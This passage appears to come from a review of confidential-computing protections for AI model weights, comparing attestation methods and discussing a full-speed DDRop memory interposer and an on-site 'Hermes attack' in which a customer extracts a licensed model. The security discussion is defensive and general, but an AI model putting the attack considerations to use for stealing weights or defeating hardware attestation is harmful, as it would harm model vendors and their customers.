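| Azure's signed certificates | Microsoft | In use |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The company that operates the server | Specification published, tools not released |
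| Proof of Cloud, first level | People who inspect the hardware | In use, but each CPU needs a separate check |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A security chip (TPM) linked to the confidential VM | Not deployed |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposed the last of these methods. At the time of the review, Google did not sign a statement that a TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in one of its data centres, although it was reportedly working on one. The developer could therefore run Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get an attestation that looked like it came from Google.

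All of these methods require some trust in the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A customer still has to trust fewer people than on an ordinary server, where any administrator with enough privileges could copy the weights remotely. The research group Flashbots considers this remaining need for trust a minor problem for a company that rents from a large cloud provider, because the company has a contract and can take legal action. Ritual's review is more cautious because a government could secretly compel the provider to cooperate.

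Seals and intrusion sensors can warn a company that keeps its own servers in a shared data centre and can inspect them, but a cloud customer has to rely on the operator's inspection. Checking the memory's speed could have exposed some earlier interposers, which had to slow the bus down, but the DDRop board runs at full speed. Installing it takes only minutes. A customer might notice the outage, but not if the attacker installed the board before the customer began using the server.

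These safeguards are weakest in the Hermes attack's scenario, where a vendor installs a licensed model at a customer's site and the customer is the attacker. The customer controls the building, can take the server offline and has plenty of time. Confirming the server's location would not help the vendor, because the server is meant to be at the attacker's site. A vendor that cannot accept this risk would have to keep the weights in its own data centre and sell access to the model instead.
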